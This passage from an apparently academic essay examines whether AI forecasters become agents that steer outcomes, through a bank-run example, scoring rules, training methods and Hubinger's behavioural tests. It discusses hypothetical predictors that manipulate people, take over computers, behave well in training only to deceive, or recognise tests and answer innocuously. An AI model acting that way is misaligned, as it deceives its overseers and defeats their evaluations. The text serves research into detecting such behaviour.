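With a baseline of 0.1, the refitted program does more damage than the best-scoring one. By announcing 0.25 instead of 0, it causes 15 extra runs in every 100 months. But it announces 0.25 only because runs have been happening 25% of the time, while the best-scoring program announces 0 because of how the announcement will affect runs.

One can tell the two apart by changing what announcements do while keeping the records the same:

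| Effect of announcing q | Chance of a run | Refitting settles at | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightens depositors | 0.1 + 0.6q | 0.25 | 0 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leads the authorities to support the bank | 0.4 − 0.6q | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The refitted program makes the same forecast in all three towns, because the records it is fitted to contain a run in 25% of months in each. Selection by score produces a different forecast in each town. By the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues, the selection process is therefore an agent whose goal is a low error. Refitting is also somewhat sensitive to consequences, since it would settle at 0.14 if depositors responded half as strongly. But the forecast would change only because the records had changed first, so the test has to hold the records fixed.

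The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, draws a similar distinction for people. A player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or decide to lose it because she sees an advantage in losing. Either way she expects to lose, but she bases the prediction on evidence and the decision on reasons for acting. In these terms, 0.25 is a prediction and 0 is more like a decision, since the evidence is that runs happen 10% of the time when the program announces 0.

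Hieronymi also argues that prediction and decision can coexist. A woman may be sure that she will adopt a child because she trusts a friend who is sure of it, but she still has to make the decision. If this is right, a system's ability to predict its own outputs doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

Much of the research on performative prediction aims for models that perform well after release. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data they induce. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any performative prediction problem can be restated as a reinforcement learning problem. They also show that when people adapt to a classifier to get a better result, the optimal classifier is the best move for a player who goes first and anticipates the others' response. A developer who minimises performative risk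 is therefore building something that chooses its influence, even if it is called a predictor.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

Developers who want honest forecasts usually use a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, under which a forecaster expects the best score from reporting the true probability. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when the forecast does affect the outcome, proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Chan proposes a class of rules that avoids this problem in a model where users can audit the forecaster.

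Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, look for rules that reward *fixed points*, forecasts that still match the expert's beliefs after their release. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is bounded, they prove that some rule makes the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes. At the bank, for example, one could pay the forecaster

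e^(kq) × (1 + k(y − q)),

where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The most profitable forecast is then 0.25 + 1.5/k, which is 0.40 if k is 10 and 0.265 if k is 100. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. In their simulations, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10%.

Another approach is to change the training instead of the score. In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider training that ignores the forecast's own influence. At q = 0.25, a learner that accounted for the forecast's effect on depositors would lower its forecast, because the expected error rises by 0.3 per unit of q. If training treats the outcomes as given, the slope is 2(q − r), which is zero at q = 0.25, so the forecast stays there. Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training for their non-agentic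 predictor, which likewise keeps the effects of releasing a forecast out of the training signal.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a machine built only to make accurate predictions. Because people believe it, a forecast that stocks will rise makes them rise. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer isn't separate from its prediction of what it will observe, so it makes no sense to ask how one depends on the other. But announcing a prediction, unlike holding it privately, is an event in the world. Suppose depositors react to a program's announced probability q of a bank run. Then P(run | do(announce q)) depends on q, whatever probability the program assigns internally.

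One commenter on the forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* defends ordinary predictors on different grounds. Developers normally fit them to past observations, which new forecasts can't change. If part of a model adjusted its forecasts to make later events more predictable, the model would fit the past data less well, and training would weaken that part. For example, if bank runs occurred in 25% of the recorded months, forecasting 0 instead of 0.25 would raise the average squared error on those records from 0.1875 to 0.25. That calculation would leave out any benefit from calmer depositors in future months.

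This is a good argument against deliberate steering, but repeated retraining can still produce self-fulfilling forecasts without anyone looking for them. Suppose the program announces either "run" or "calm" each month, choosing each as often as it occurred in the latest records. An announcement of calm always comes true, and an announcement of a run comes true 99% of the time. Runs are therefore slightly rarer than announcements of them, so each refit reduces the share of run announcements by 1%, which halves it about every 69 refits. Eventually the program announces only calm, although the procedure never compares a calm town with a panicking one. If announcements of a run always came true and announcements of calm occasionally failed, the program would end up correctly forecasting a run every month.

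*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* adds that a predictor can produce such forecasts without a detailed model of itself. It may have only a rough outside view of itself, and believing that extremely accurate predictors exist could be enough.

The post about consequentialism goes further and argues that the best predictor may contain goal-directed reasoning, even if all its training data are fixed. A capable predictor makes thousands of choices a second about which inputs to attend to, what to compute and when to stop, and training shapes these choices to improve accuracy. The post tentatively predicts that the predictor would also manipulate people or take over a computer if it later became able to improve its accuracy that way.

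The author doubts that training would weaken such a predictor, as the commenter had argued, because it would behave like an ordinary predictor throughout training, at first out of ignorance and later to deceive. The commenter replies that gradient descent would have to build such a system gradually. An early version would sometimes mistake training for real use and give a manipulative, less accurate forecast, which training would correct. Good performance in training also doesn't favour this kind of system over others, since a program that crashed after release would have performed equally well.

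Each side seems partly right. Training on fixed records gives a model no reason to steer, but it also can't rule out a model that starts steering later, so the question is which kinds of model training tends to produce. (Working out a chess champion's next move is also goal-directed reasoning, but it isn't steering.)

The post also discusses a *counterfactual oracle*, which predicts what would happen if it gave no answer. In the bank example, if silence has the same effect as a forecast of 0, the correct answer is 0.1. The oracle can't use its answer to steer the imagined event, because that event happens without the answer. But if somebody publishes the answer, the chance of a run rises to 0.16. The method also requires the oracle to optimize only its current prediction. A commenter objects that people in the imagined world might notice the oracle's silence and behave oddly.

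### When training exposes an incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a learner to change its own future data. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would adopt it given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner does adopt it. At the bank, the incentive to announce 0 is present however the developers train the program. It stays hidden when they fit the program to past records, but is revealed when they select programs by their scores after release.

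In the first test, a learner must predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The intended answer is 0 for both. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the other number predictable at the next step. Learners that used ordinary gradient descent passed the test by staying close to the intended answer.

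The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed the test, although the performance measure hadn't changed. The bank example shows why. A program that happened to drift from 0.25 to 0.20 would have an expected error of 0.172 instead of 0.1875, so it would be more likely to survive, as would a copy that drifted further.

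In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by half a point in the current round but lowers its reward by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should defect. Learners defected after ordinary training but often cooperated after population-based training.

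Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that accompany it, failed in three of five runs without any selection among learners, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its moves mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which loses half a point, so cooperation looks better than it is. This resembles self-delusion, because the learner treats its present move as evidence about its previous one. A learner can therefore appear to invest in the future without planning, because it has mistaken what causes its rewards.

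Krueger and colleagues also tried *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training in both tests. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner but changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Context swapping wouldn't help at the bank either, because an announcement affects the outcome used to score it.

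The learners in these experiments were tiny by today's standards. The results show that a change in training can expose an existing incentive, but they don't show how often large models act on such incentives.

### Behavioural tests

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed tests for the related question of whether a model that gives helpful answers is an agent trying to help or is predicting what a helpful system would write. If someone gives the model reliable information about what most helpful systems do, a predictor should change its answers to match, while an agent should change its answers less.

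An agent's answers may still change somewhat, as Hubinger acknowledges, because the choices of other helpful systems are evidence about what helps. Suppose a model puts the odds at 4 to 1 that answer A is more helpful than answer B, then learns that most helpful systems choose B. If the majority is right 70% of the time in such cases, the odds fall to 12 to 7, and an agent sticks with A. If the majority is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 4 to 9, and the agent switches to B. A predictor switches in both cases. Hubinger therefore considers the test more useful for comparing models than for classifying a single one. The test also requires the model to believe the information. It might give a clearer result with a question whose answer the model can check. For example, an agent should still add up a sum correctly after being told that most helpful systems get it wrong.

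Another test is to fill the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. A predictor should infer that the system it is predicting behaves badly and continue the pattern, whereas an agent that wants to act well should do so regardless of the examples.

Sinha and colleagues' addition experiments come close to this test, although they used mistakes rather than misconduct. By Hubinger's criterion, the reasoning models that kept adding correctly when given a record full of errors behaved more like agents, unless they were ignoring the record.

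The test can also misclassify both agents and predictors. An agent trying to be helpful might produce more bad examples because it takes the ones it was given as a sign of what the user wants. A predictor trained on texts in which authors correct themselves might improve after a series of errors.

Hubinger's tests also cover models that behave well only to avoid correction. Suppose 99% of such models would recognise a trap and behave well in it. A single such agent will most likely pass no matter how often the test is repeated. A predictor that imitates the whole range of these models should fail in about 1% of its answers, so 500 answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. An agent that behaved somewhat randomly could produce the same result.

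These tests show whether a model's behaviour depends on evidence about the kind of system it might be predicting. They don't vary the effects of the model's outputs, so they can't show whether it chooses outputs for those effects. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to tell whether predictions caused a shift in a stream of data. Detecting such a shift wouldn't show that the model chose its predictions to cause it, because the refitted program at the bank causes one without choosing to.

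A developer could test for steering more directly by describing each of the three towns' records and its response to announcements, then asking the model for a public forecast. An honest forecaster that understood the descriptions would give 0.25 for every town, and so would a program that only copied the frequency in the records. A model that steered to improve its score would give 0, 0.25 and 0.32. The test would miss a model that steered for some other purpose, unless that purpose also favoured different forecasts in the three towns. It would also miss a model that recognised the test and answered 0.25 each time.
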